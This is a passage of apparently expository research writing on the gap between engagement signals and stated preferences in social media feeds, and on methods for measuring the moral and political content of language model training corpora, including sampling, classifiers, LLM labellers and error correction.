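Milli and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge the tweets' content, and its judgments broadly agreed with the participants'. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. Of the participants, 53% were under 35, compared with 33% in the survey.

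### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers then built a third timeline from the answers, in an exploratory analysis they had not preregistered. Each tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't. They made her stated preference timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

This timeline was happier than Twitter's, and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The timeline also had fewer tweets that were hostile towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People seem to dislike hostile tweets mainly when their own side is the target, so a feed that gives them what they ask for could reinforce the views they already hold.

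The increase in tweets from readers' own side may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile tweets became much rarer and the increase disappeared. The pool of tweets was also very small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had supplied about half of it. If that ranking had already left out polite tweets from the other side, a reader couldn't say she wanted them.

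Agan and others found the opposite pattern on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from others of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, a tester who assumes that bias in clicks is always impulsive and that stated wishes are always fair-minded will be wrong about politics.

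### Longer experiments on platforms

The audit captured a few moments in 2023 and couldn't show whether people were better or worse off after weeks of ranked tweets. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. This group had only about 1,200 people, so the study could have missed a small gain or loss.

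The experiment also shows a weakness of the chronological timeline as a baseline. People who switched to the ranked feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological one. People already on the ranked feed did not change whom they followed when they left it. So earlier ranking partly determines whom a person follows, and comparing the two feeds at one moment misses that effect.

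*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest newer experiment, tested rankings that no platform uses. It used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five rankings promoted or added material that the researchers expected to reduce political hostility, such as compassionate comments, news from credible outlets, and posts that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. On average, the five rankings moved people's feelings towards the two parties 1.5 points closer together on a 100-point scale.

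Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2. So X's own ranking did not maximise the time people spent there. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD, so the extra time on X did not come with a better reported experience. The decline in reported experience was largest for people who got more credible news (0.068 SD) and those who got posts that contradict stereotypes (0.064 SD). These effects are tiny, but they count against the idea that people will be happier with a feed if researchers fill it with worthy material.

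### Coins, clicks and declared interests in news

People say they want better news. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and asked them to scroll and react as they normally would. Four posts came from low-quality sources: an untrustworthy outlet, a conspiracy page and two highly partisan pages. Participants then saw eight different posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but hadn't engaged with high-quality sources significantly more in the first feed.

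Using new posts for the coins prevents participants from simply rewarding whatever they have just clicked on. But if one set has a dull fact-check and the other has a lively one, that could create a difference that has nothing to do with the reader.

The selection of participants is a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people about the gap, so they kept only those who engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave its category at most one coin. All the reported results come from 20 such people, and a group chosen this way will tend to show a gap even if young adults in general don't.

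The paper's figures imply that 34 of the 38 people who reached this stage, or 89%, met the rule. That is impressive only if the rule is hard to meet, which depends on whether a category is a single kind of source or all the low-quality sources together. The paper doesn't make this clear. If a category is a single kind, a person who engaged with two low-quality posts and then scattered ten coins at random over eight posts would also meet the rule 89% of the time. Someone placing coins at random would almost never meet it if the category covers all four low-quality posts.

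In the interviews, participants arranged up to 15 posts into a feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a feed ranked by engagement (likes and other reactions) even less than random feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top. They also mixed political sides about as much as the engagement feed did, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that stated preferences need not produce echo chambers. This is weak evidence against the pattern in the Twitter audit, because the researchers had balanced the 15 posts politically and people may be more even-handed when they choose for somebody else.

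*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) uses data on natural behaviour from January to June 2026 in a mobile news app whose users select the categories that interest them. For 77.22% of the 698 readers with a profile and recorded clicks, the category they clicked on most was one of their declared interests.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because many people declare several interests and click on the same popular categories. When Park gave each reader another reader's declared interests, the interests still matched the clicks 61.54% of the time. When he drew random interests according to how common each category was, they matched 54.81% of the time. Readers' real profiles closed about 41% of the gap between 61.54% and a perfect match.

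A stricter measure gives a much lower average, 0.23. It divides the number of categories that are both among a reader's declared interests and among her three most clicked by the number in either group. But a reader can score low without acting against her wishes. A reader who declares eight interests and clicks mainly on three of them scores $3/8$, or 0.375. Someone who declares five and clicks on one story, in one of those categories, scores 0.2. In the third of readers with the least overlap, the median reader had clicked twice in six months. Among readers with at least five clicks, the average rose to 0.30.

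The app's layout also affected the clicks, 65.4% of which came from headline sections. Park found that readers' profiles gave an average weight of 0.195 to the category they clicked most when the clicks came from category pages, and 0.122 when they came from headlines. Readers who go looking for sport have usually said they like it, whereas tapping a headline is partly a reaction to what an editor chose. A tester who counts all clicks together will therefore mistake some of the editor's preferences for the readers'.

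### How more use can mean less benefit

People often explain the gap by saying that platforms put profit before their users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that it can arise even when a platform cares only about its users' benefit, as long as it judges that benefit by how long they stay. In their model:

1. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the site at all.
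2. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective self. It also costs $W$, which is what she would have gained by spending the time elsewhere.
3. After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her but still cost $W$.
4. After each item, the impulsive self grabs the next one with probability $p$, before the reflective self can react. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

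She therefore sees $1/(1-q)$ items on average while she is still interested, and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. After that, her impulsive self keeps her there for another $p/(1-p)$ items, and she loses $W$ on each. If she visits, her expected benefit $B$ and the expected number of items $T$ are:

$$B = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $B$ would be negative, she stays away. Suppose $\bar v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, and the platform raises $p$ by making its items harder to stop reading, for example with cliffhangers.

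| Chance $p$ that she continues on impulse | Items per visit | Her benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

With each of the first three increases in $p$, she reads more and benefits less. A platform that keeps increasing $p$ while visits get longer will stop at 15 items, where she gains nothing. If it goes any further, she quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens for any starting values, as long as the user benefited at first.

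Suppose the platform had instead made its items interesting for longer, so that she wanted 14 of them and never continued on impulse. She would again see 14 items per visit, but her benefit would be 7 rather than 1. The platform can't use the length of visits to distinguish these cases.

In this model, material that is hard to put down can be good for her. If each item's value also rises with $p$, for example as $1.5 + 0.4p$, her benefit rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls as $p$ increases further, reaching zero when she reads about 18.6 items. So a rule that removed everything compulsive would make her worse off too.

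The model shows that more use can mean less benefit, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones, a choice of standard that click data can't justify. In the model, only the reflective self decides whether to visit, so the number of visits is a better measure of benefit than their length. In real life, people also open apps out of habit, but a tester who has both figures should still give more weight to visits.

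### People also misjudge their own preferences

One argument for relying on clicks is that people's statements are unreliable too. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* with 50 people who handle email at work. Each participant saw 15 pairs of invented email situations and chose the one in each pair where they would prefer an AI program's help. The situations varied in urgency, the effort of writing the reply, the sender's importance and whether the email was routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by how much they mattered.

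On average, they ranked urgency first, although it was unrelated to which situations they had chosen. Effort was the only factor that significantly predicted the choices, with a correlation of 0.60. Lai and colleagues then tested simple rules that weighted the four factors. Weights based on what people said mattered predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves.

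The study is weaker evidence against surveys than its title suggests. Urgency and effort had nearly the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18), and the best rule beat the stated weights by fewer than four points. The "behaviour" was also a series of answers about imaginary emails, so the study compares what people say when choosing between particular cases with what they say matters in general.

People seem to be worse at explaining their choices in general than at judging a particular case, so Milli and colleagues' questions about individual tweets are safer than questions about general preferences. Park's readers had declared interest in whole categories, so some of the mismatch with their clicks may come from poor self-knowledge rather than a lack of self-control. The timing of the question also matters. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave straight after a choice, but in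 66% of their accounts at the end.

Memory and self-image can distort reports about media in the same way. A reader who thinks of herself as interested in politics may say she wants political news and then find it boring. Stray and colleagues' finding about added news is consistent with this. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of participants the feed they asked for, then asking everyone again after a month.

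### Votes and viewing time as selectors of training text

Developers of training corpora have used some kinds of engagement directly, while others reach the text only by influencing what people write.

| Signal | What else it can mean besides approval | How it can affect a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | Amusement, loyalty to the author, agreement with a title | Developers choose pages or train classifiers with it |
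| Reply or share | Disagreement, mockery | Platforms promote the post, and the reply is itself new text |
| Click | Curiosity, a misleading headline | Publishers write more of the same |
| Viewing time | Habit, confusion, outrage, a forgotten tab | Platforms promote similar material, and people make more of it |

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) is the clearest case of selection by votes. Its training corpus, WebText, consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. OpenAI took this as a sign that people had found the page interesting, educational or funny. Votes are better evidence of approval than viewing time, because voting is deliberate and people who dislike a post can vote against it. But a person can upvote a page for being funny without thinking it is right, and can vote on a link without opening the page.

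The rule also favours posts that many people see. Suppose 60% of voters like a page. The chance that upvotes exceed downvotes by at least three is 34% if five people vote and 84% if fifty do, even though the page is equally popular in both cases. A niche page that everybody likes fails if only two people vote on it.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which uses votes on answers to questions, deals with part of this problem. It notes that exposure, the author's reputation, the platform's recommendations and time all affect the number of votes, so it compares only answers to the same question. It sorts the answers to each question into four levels of engagement, and still calls the result a measure of engagement rather than preference.

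DCLM's filter relies less on votes. The simple explanations from Reddit in its reference text were highly voted answers, but the classifier was trained to tell them apart from ordinary web pages, not from answers that people had voted down. It will have learnt mostly how a simple explanation differs from an average page, and little about why readers preferred one explanation to another. Researchers could check this by training a second classifier on high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same questions. If the two classifiers' scores for web pages were only weakly related, readers' approval would have had little to do with which pages DCLM kept.

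Viewing time can't be used to select pages for an open corpus in this way, because companies keep their viewing logs private. It can still change what people write. Milli and colleagues warn that users may learn to produce whatever engagement ranking rewards, which would then appear in the chronological timeline too. Publishers have a similar incentive on the open web. For example, a site might start with 20% gossip stories, each of which gets twice as many clicks as any other story. If the editor sets each month's mix in proportion to the previous month's clicks, gossip will rise to 33% after one month, 50% after two and 67% after three. A crawler that visited after the third month would find mostly gossip, even if every reader had said in a survey that they wanted less.

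Real publishers rarely follow clicks this closely, and readers get tired of repetition. How a site earns its money probably matters a great deal. An advertising site earns money from each click, including the ones readers regret, whereas a subscriber can look back over a month and cancel. Researchers could compare subscription sites with advertising sites that cover the same subjects. If clicks pull the text away from what readers want, the text on advertising sites should be further from what their readers say they want. Subscribers differ from other readers in income and education, so researchers would have to survey each site's readers separately.

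## Measuring the moral content of a body of text

Before anyone can say that a corpus leans one way on divorce, or that one site's text is further than another's from what its readers want, someone has to turn the text into numbers. The work has seven steps:

1. Fix the unit, such as a page, a paragraph or a sentence.
2. Draw a random sample of units from the corpus.
3. Choose what to measure.
4. Choose an instrument, which can be a word list, a trained classifier or a language model that labels text on request.
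5. Have people label some pages from the same corpus, and check the instrument against their labels.
6. Correct the counts for the errors this check finds.
7. Report the uncertainty that comes from the sampling and from the instrument.

Most published work concentrates on the instrument. Validation and correction get less attention, although they can reverse a result.

### Units and random samples

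Longer texts produce more matches with moral word lists, as they do with word blocklists. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted moral words with three word lists, and the counts correlated with text length at 0.59, 0.72 and 0.98. One 140-word Reddit post scored for authority because it contained the word "refuse" once. Dividing the counts by text length removes most of this effect.

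Counting pages also gives a two-line comment the same weight as a book, though a model learns from every token. If a corpus has 1.77 left-leaning pages for each right-leaning one, and the left-leaning pages are twice as long on average, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning tokens is about 3.5.

A corpus of several terabytes is awkward to shuffle, and the tester may not know how many documents it holds. Reservoir sampling gets around both problems in a single pass. The program keeps the first $N$ documents. When it reads document number $k$ after that, it keeps the document with probability $N/k$, and makes room by discarding one of the $N$ it already holds, chosen at random. If each earlier document was in the sample with probability $N/(k-1)$, its chance of still being there is now:

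$$\frac{N}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{N}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\right)=\frac{N}{k}$$

So every document has the same chance, wherever it came in the file.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used this method on Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the OLMo 3 models. They excluded the code and mathematics sections, drew 500,000 documents, and kept the 473,837 that were in English. Their percentages therefore describe English prose, not the whole training mix.

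### What to measure

| | Labels | Question about the text | What people could answer for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | Which moral concerns does it raise? | Moral Foundations Questionnaire |
| Schwartz's basic values | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism | Which goals in life does it appeal to? | Portrait Values Questionnaire |
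| Stance on a named issue | Support, oppose, neutral | Which side does it take? | An opinion poll on the same issue |

*A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) defines the five foundations. Care is concern for those who suffer, and fairness covers justice and honest dealing. Loyalty is allegiance to one's group, and authority is respect for legitimate rank and tradition. Sanctity, also called purity, means avoiding physical or moral contamination. Some later versions of the theory add liberty, or split fairness into equality and proportionality (getting what one has earned).

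A foundation label identifies the moral concern a text raises but not the position the text takes on it. A page that wants to protect unborn children and a page that wants to protect women from dangerous abortions both count as care. Nguyen and colleagues chose not to separate praise from condemnation, and the tweet their classifier scored highest for authority is by a supporter of civil disobedience. A corpus could therefore score high for authority because its writers resent authority.

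Schwartz's ten values cover more than morality, but they can be hard to recognise in text. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) brings together 16 datasets, three of which contain text labelled with these values. In one of the three, annotators labelled the claim that homeschooling denies children "critical life skills" as an appeal to tradition. A language model labelled it differently, and it isn't obvious that the model was wrong.

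Stance on a named issue is the best choice for comparing a corpus with the public, because a poll can ask about the same issue. Ceron and colleagues had a language model read each document for eight issues, such as restrictive migration policy. The prompt first asks whether the text discusses the issue at all, and then whether it supports it, opposes it or stays neutral. With $S$ supporting and $O$ opposing documents, the score is:

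$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

Labelling mistakes can pull this score toward zero. If 60 documents support a policy and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.5. If the labeller also counts 40 neutral documents as opinions, 20 on each side, the score falls to 0.33.

Moral foundations are better for comparing two corpora than for comparing a corpus with people. A questionnaire measures how much people care about loyalty, whereas a word count measures how often writers mention it, and the two have no common scale. The *YourMorals* dataset could help connect them. It contains 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who also filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses it to predict people's values from their writing. Researchers could use it to check whether people who score high on loyalty write about loyalty more than others do. If they don't,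 counts of moral language are weak evidence of what writers value.

### Word lists

A word list assigns words to moral foundations, and a program counts the matching words for each foundation. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary (2012) has nearly 600 words. A second version has over 2,000, and the extended version has about 3,200, with each word weighted for several foundations. The method is easy to inspect and takes little computing power, and a program could run it over an entire corpus.

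The lists differ greatly in which words they include as moral language. Nguyen and colleagues found that the original and second versions share only 281 words, and that 89.5% of the words in the extended version appear in neither. The second version assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care, so posts about mothers scored higher for care regardless of what else they contained.

Many moral words also have non-moral uses. A word list that includes "care", "authority" and "fair" will produce false matches in an advertisement for skin care, a port authority's timetable and a forecast of fair weather. Commercial pages make false matches a bigger problem on the web than in political tweets. A tester can detect them by reading 50 random matches for each of the 20 words that match most often.

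These errors can change conclusions. An earlier study used the second version to label Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. In posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness seemed prominent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own classifier, only loyalty seemed prominent in those posts.

### Trained classifiers

Researchers train a classifier by showing a small language model thousands of texts that people have labelled. Its results depend heavily on which texts are used.

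| Dataset | Text | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, such as Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy | At least three trained annotators per tweet |
| News data behind the extended word list | 34,262 sentences from about 1,000 articles, mostly on politics | Paid workers who highlighted passages |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 16,123 comments from 12 forums | At least three trained students per comment |
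| Facebook vaccination posts | 1,509 posts for and against vaccination | Nine researchers |

Even the corpus sizes vary between papers. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), which translates the Twitter and Reddit posts into Polish, counts 17,886 Reddit posts, as do Nguyen and colleagues. Two scores on "the Reddit corpus" may therefore be based on different comments.

Papers usually report accuracy through precision, the share of flagged texts that really contain the label, and recall, the share of texts with the label that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

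$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on Twitter, Reddit and Facebook posts and tested them on other posts from the same collections. The average F1 over ten moral labels was 0.48 for the better version of MoralBERT, 0.31 for GPT-4, and 0.26 for a word list called MoralStrength. They then trained MoralBERT on only the Twitter and Reddit posts and tested it on the Facebook posts. It scored 0.24 and GPT-4 scored 0.25, so training no longer gave MoralBERT an advantage over GPT-4.

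Mformer, the classifier by Nguyen and colleagues, was trained on the Twitter, news and Reddit data. They report a different measure, the chance that the classifier scores a random text with a given label above a random text without it, where guessing gives 0.5. Mformer reached 0.83 to 0.85 overall but only 0.71 to 0.75 on news. For the news data, workers highlighted passages in whole articles, which the researchers later split into sentences, so some sentences have a label that made sense only in context. Web pages could have the same problem if people label one unit of text and the classifier scores another.

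F1 also hides the error that matters most for a count. The number of texts a classifier flags, divided by the number that really have the label, equals $R/P$. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, tested classifiers on tweets after training them either on other tweets or on Reddit comments. Their precision and recall imply roughly these counts:

| Tweets flagged for every 100 that raise the concern | Trained on Twitter | Trained on Reddit |
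|---|---|---|
| Care | 97 | 83 |
| Fairness | 98 | 30 |
| Loyalty | 79 | 62 |
| Authority | 100 | 57 |
| Purity | 76 | 32 |

A tester who used the Reddit classifier on tweets would conclude that people on Twitter care far more about harm than about fairness, mostly because the classifier misses fairness. It does so partly because the Reddit corpus splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which Trager and colleagues had to recombine. A classifier trained on tweets flagged nearly twice as many Reddit comments for authority as it should have. Web pages differ from both kinds of post, so a classifier trained on either could overcount or undercount moral content there.

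### Language models as labellers

A tester can also give a language model the text and a description of the labels, and ask which apply. Trager and colleagues found that language models prompted this way did worse on the Reddit corpus than trained classifiers. BERT, a small model from 2018 that they trained on the corpus, scored 0.62 for care and 0.40 for authority, while the best prompted model scored 0.44 and 0.25.

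Those prompted models, Llama 3 and Ministral, had only 8 billion parameters. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested three much larger models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, on Twitter, news and Reddit data. It treated each model as one more annotator, and estimated the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for people, but they wrongly found moral content 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for people.

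The finding that language models lag is therefore out of date as a general claim, though the ranking by Skorski and Landowska flatters the models for use on the web. It gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and false alarms do more damage when few pages have the label. On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 16.5% of comments that raised authority and wrongly flagged 17.2% of the rest. If 3% of web pages raise authority and these rates still hold, it will flag

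$$0.03\times0.835+0.97\times0.172\approx19.2\%$$

of pages, more than six times too many. The correction used earlier for detectors of machine-written text recovers the 3%, but only with the right false alarm rate. A tester who believed the rate was 15.2% would get 5.8%.

When a language model labels the text, the prompt affects the results. Chen and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o mini about all five moral foundations in one request, instead of one at a time, raised F1 on Reddit from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Adding definitions or examples did not significantly help. A tester should therefore choose the prompt before seeing the results, and publish it.

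A large language model seems a better starting point for measuring the moral content of web pages than a classifier trained on social media, because most web pages are very unlike the classifier's training data. A smaller language model may be nearly as good. *Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì, 2024) reports that a smaller model, used to test whether a text implies a statement such as "This text conveys the moral values of care", was competitive with GPT-3. But GPT-3 is a weak standard now, and these comparisons all used text from social media and news, not a general sample of the web.

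### Samples and whole corpora

No published study appears to have labelled a pretraining corpus for moral foundations or for Schwartz's values. In the closest work, Ceron and colleagues labelled political leaning and stance in samples from four pretraining corpora. They cite a 2026 study by You and others that searched one corpus, C4, for political content using keywords on narrow topics.

Computing time is one reason to sample. Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to label 100,000 documents for political leaning. At that speed, labelling the 23.6 billion pages left in Essential-Web after its rule-based filters would take one processor about 650 years. Labelling every page would also add very little precision for common subjects. In a sample of 473,837 documents, a share of 3.84% has a sampling error of about 0.06 percentage points either way.

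A sample of the whole corpus may contain too few documents on a rare subject to measure the balance of opinion. If one document in 100,000 argues about assisted dying, a sample of 500,000 contains about five. The tester then has to search the whole corpus for pages on the subject and label a sample of the results. Keywords will miss some relevant pages, such as a widow's account of her husband's last week that never uses the official terms, so the tester should vary the search and see whether the balance of opinion changes.

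### People who label the pages

The labels that people give are the standard for every instrument, and people disagree. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Preniqi and colleagues report a score of 0.32 for the Facebook posts. Ceron and colleagues had two annotators label 200 documents and report an average of 0.655. Their scores ranged from 0.887 for environmental protection to 0.483 for restrictive financial policy, so a measured skew on the first topic is more trustworthy than one on the second.

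Kappa is often low when a label is rare, so many papers report an adjusted version, which for a yes-or-no label is $2p_o-1$. The adjusted version can be misleadingly high. Skorski and Landowska give an adjusted agreement of 0.83 for sanctity on Reddit, but two annotators who each ticked "sanctity" for a random 4.5% of comments would get the same score, because both would leave the box empty for nearly all comments. The tester should also report how often a second annotator confirms a positive label.

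The rule for combining annotators' labels matters even more for a count. Trager and colleagues accept a label when at least half of a comment's annotators chose it, so 2.0% of the Reddit comments are labeled purity and 6.5% authority. Nguyen and colleagues accept a label when at least one annotator chose it, and get 9.8% for purity and 19.2% for authority from nearly the same comments.

None of these percentages describes Reddit as a whole, because moral comments were so rare that Trager and colleagues took half of their sample from the 5% of comments with the most moral wording. This sampling gives a classifier enough examples to learn from, but it makes precision look better than it would be on ordinary pages. The annotators were students at one private American institution, and they were more liberal and from richer families than the average American.

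### Correcting a count

Ceron and colleagues' first classifier labels each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and "neutral" includes text with no politics in it. It combines the labels of two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. If one model labels a document left or right and the other labels it neutral, the classifier keeps the political label. If one labels it left and the other right, the classifier uses Gemma's label. Ceron and colleagues favoured recall over precision in this design because they expected the later stance step to remove some false positives.

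The classifier labelled 3.84% of the Dolma 3 documents left-leaning and 2.17% right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77. But it misses left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. Dividing each share by its recall corrects for the misses:

| Recall figures | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| From news articles (0.59 left, 0.75 right) | 6.51% | 2.89% | 2.25 |
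| From web documents (0.81 left, 0.89 right) | 4.74% | 2.44% | 1.94 |

The web figures are the better choice because the test documents came from Dolma. These figures are probably still too high, since Ceron and colleagues kept only documents whose stances all pointed the same way, and a page with mixed views is harder to classify.

This correction ignores false positives, and about 94% of the documents carry the neutral label. Let $q_L$ be the share of documents labelled left, $r_L$ the recall for left, $f_L$ the share of neutral documents wrongly labelled left, and $\pi_N$ the true share of neutral documents. If the classifier never confuses left with right, the true left-leaning share is:

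$$\pi_L=\frac{q_L-f_L\,\pi_N}{r_L}$$

The same formula holds for the right. The next table uses the web recall figures and some invented false positive rates.

| Neutral documents wrongly labelled left | Neutral documents wrongly labelled right | Corrected ratio of left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.94 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.60 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.0 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.25 |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |

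A difference of two percentage points between the false positive rates is enough to turn a left-leaning skew into a slight right-leaning one. Even if both rates were 1%, 44% of the documents labelled right-leaning would be neutral, compared with 25% of those labelled left-leaning.

The published tests don't give the error rates a tester needs. On news, the classifier wrongly gave a political label to 14% of neutral articles. At that rate, it would have wrongly labelled about 13% of Dolma 3 as political, but it labelled only 6% of the corpus as political in total. Its error rate on neutral web documents must therefore be much lower, presumably because a recipe is easier to recognise as neutral than a news report about Congress. The test on web documents can't measure that rate because it contained 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents but no neutral ones.

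A better design samples from each of the classifier's labels. Annotators who don't know the labels read, say, 500 documents that the classifier called left, 500 that it called right, and 1,000 that it called neutral. If $q_k$ is the share of the corpus with label $k$, and $a_k$ is the share of those documents that the annotators call left-leaning, then the left-leaning share of the corpus is:

$$\pi_L=\sum_k q_k\,a_k$$

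Suppose the annotators call 78% of the first group left-leaning, 3% of the second and 1% of the third, the neutral group. The estimate is $3.84\times0.78+2.17\times0.03+93.99\times0.01\approx4.0\%$. Nearly a quarter of it comes from the ten documents in the neutral group that annotators called left-leaning. With so few documents, that part of the estimate could plausibly be anything from 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points, so most of any extra reading should go to documents labelled neutral.

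The stated uncertainty should include classifier error as well as sampling error. Ceron and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.73 to 1.82 for the ratio of 1.77, which they found by repeatedly redrawing documents from their sample. This interval reflects sampling error but not the classifier's mistakes. The corrected ratio of 1.94 relies on recall figures from only 145 web documents. Sampling error in those figures widens its interval to about 1.7 to 2.2, before any allowance for false positives. Pages from one website also tend to resemble each other, so redrawing whole websites would be safer than redrawing single documents.

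### Mentioning a view and holding it

A historian can write that a regime called homosexuality a disease without holding that view. Word lists count reported views and endorsed views in the same way, and language models sometimes do too. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an old account says that the Laplanders rarely commit adultery and keep their marriages sacred. The model labeled this as a moral concern with family, but the annotators did not.

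Suppose 100 pages discuss a ban on divorce. Ten are by people who support the ban, 30 are by people who oppose it, and 60 are news reports that quote a bishop who supports it. A labeller that attributes the bishop's view to the reporters will find 70% support. Among the 40 pages whose authors take a side, 25% support the ban.

Ceron and colleagues ask separately whether a text discusses an issue and which side it takes, which helps with pages that take no side. Their test set of 200 documents had between 132 and 174 neutral ones for each issue, so it tests this to some extent. The model they used had a precision ranging from 0.69 for law and order to 0.86 for migration. But the prompt asks for the text's stance without asking who holds it. A more careful prompt would ask who expresses the view (the author, somebody quoted or a fictional character) and what the author thinks of it. To check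 a labeller, a tester could take 100 plain statements of opinion, put each inside one sentence that reports it and another that rejects it, and see whether the labels change, as they should.

Fiction has the same problem, because a novelist can write a racist character's speech without agreeing with it. Among the documents that Ceron and colleagues' classifier labelled as left- or right-leaning, one group's most typical words include "scene", "dialogue", "int" and "eyes". These look like film scripts, where "int" marks an indoor scene. The group was among the most common in the data for OLMo 3's first stage of post-training. A tester can label each page's genre and recalculate the result without fiction. A large change would mean that part of the skew came from characters' views rather than authors' views.

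A comparison with a survey should count only the views that writers endorse. Someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour may need to count every view expressed, including those in quotations and fiction, and record how the text responds to each, because during pretraining a model learns to predict a quotation in the same way as the sentences around it.

### Labellers that learned from the same web

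A language model that labels web text has also learned from web text. If one side's vocabulary is used as ordinary language on the web, the model may label that side's pages neutral, which would make the measured skew too small. Ceron and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their classifier had lower recall for left-leaning documents in both test sets and often mislabelled them as neutral. Ceron and colleagues also found that the models they tested share the leanings of their training data. But the left-leaning test documents may have been less outspoken, which would produce the same errors.

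The Twitter and Reddit corpora used as public test sets have been online for years, so a recent language model may have been trained on the posts, and perhaps the labels. Its test score could then overstate its accuracy on unlabelled pages.

When a model and people disagree, it is also hard to tell who is right. Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert about posts where the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert mostly sided with the models. In one of these posts, the writer asks whether anyone thinks that the French president Emmanuel Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No annotator saw moral language in it, while Claude Sonnet 4 found care, fairness and authority. Whether the model was perceptive or read too much into the post depends on how faint a moral concern can be and still count, and one expert's opinion can't settle that.

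A tester can measure a labeller's political lean with matched pairs. She writes 200 short texts that argue for a policy and 200 that argue against it, with the same length, tone and directness, and has left- and right-leaning readers confirm that each pair is equally outspoken. If the labeller recognises 90% of the texts on one side and 75% on the other, then in a corpus with equal numbers of each it would count 1.2 times as many texts on the first side as on the second. If the readers disagree about which pairs match, she should calculate the result separately for the pairs each group accepts, and report both.

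## Comparing the text, the public and the model

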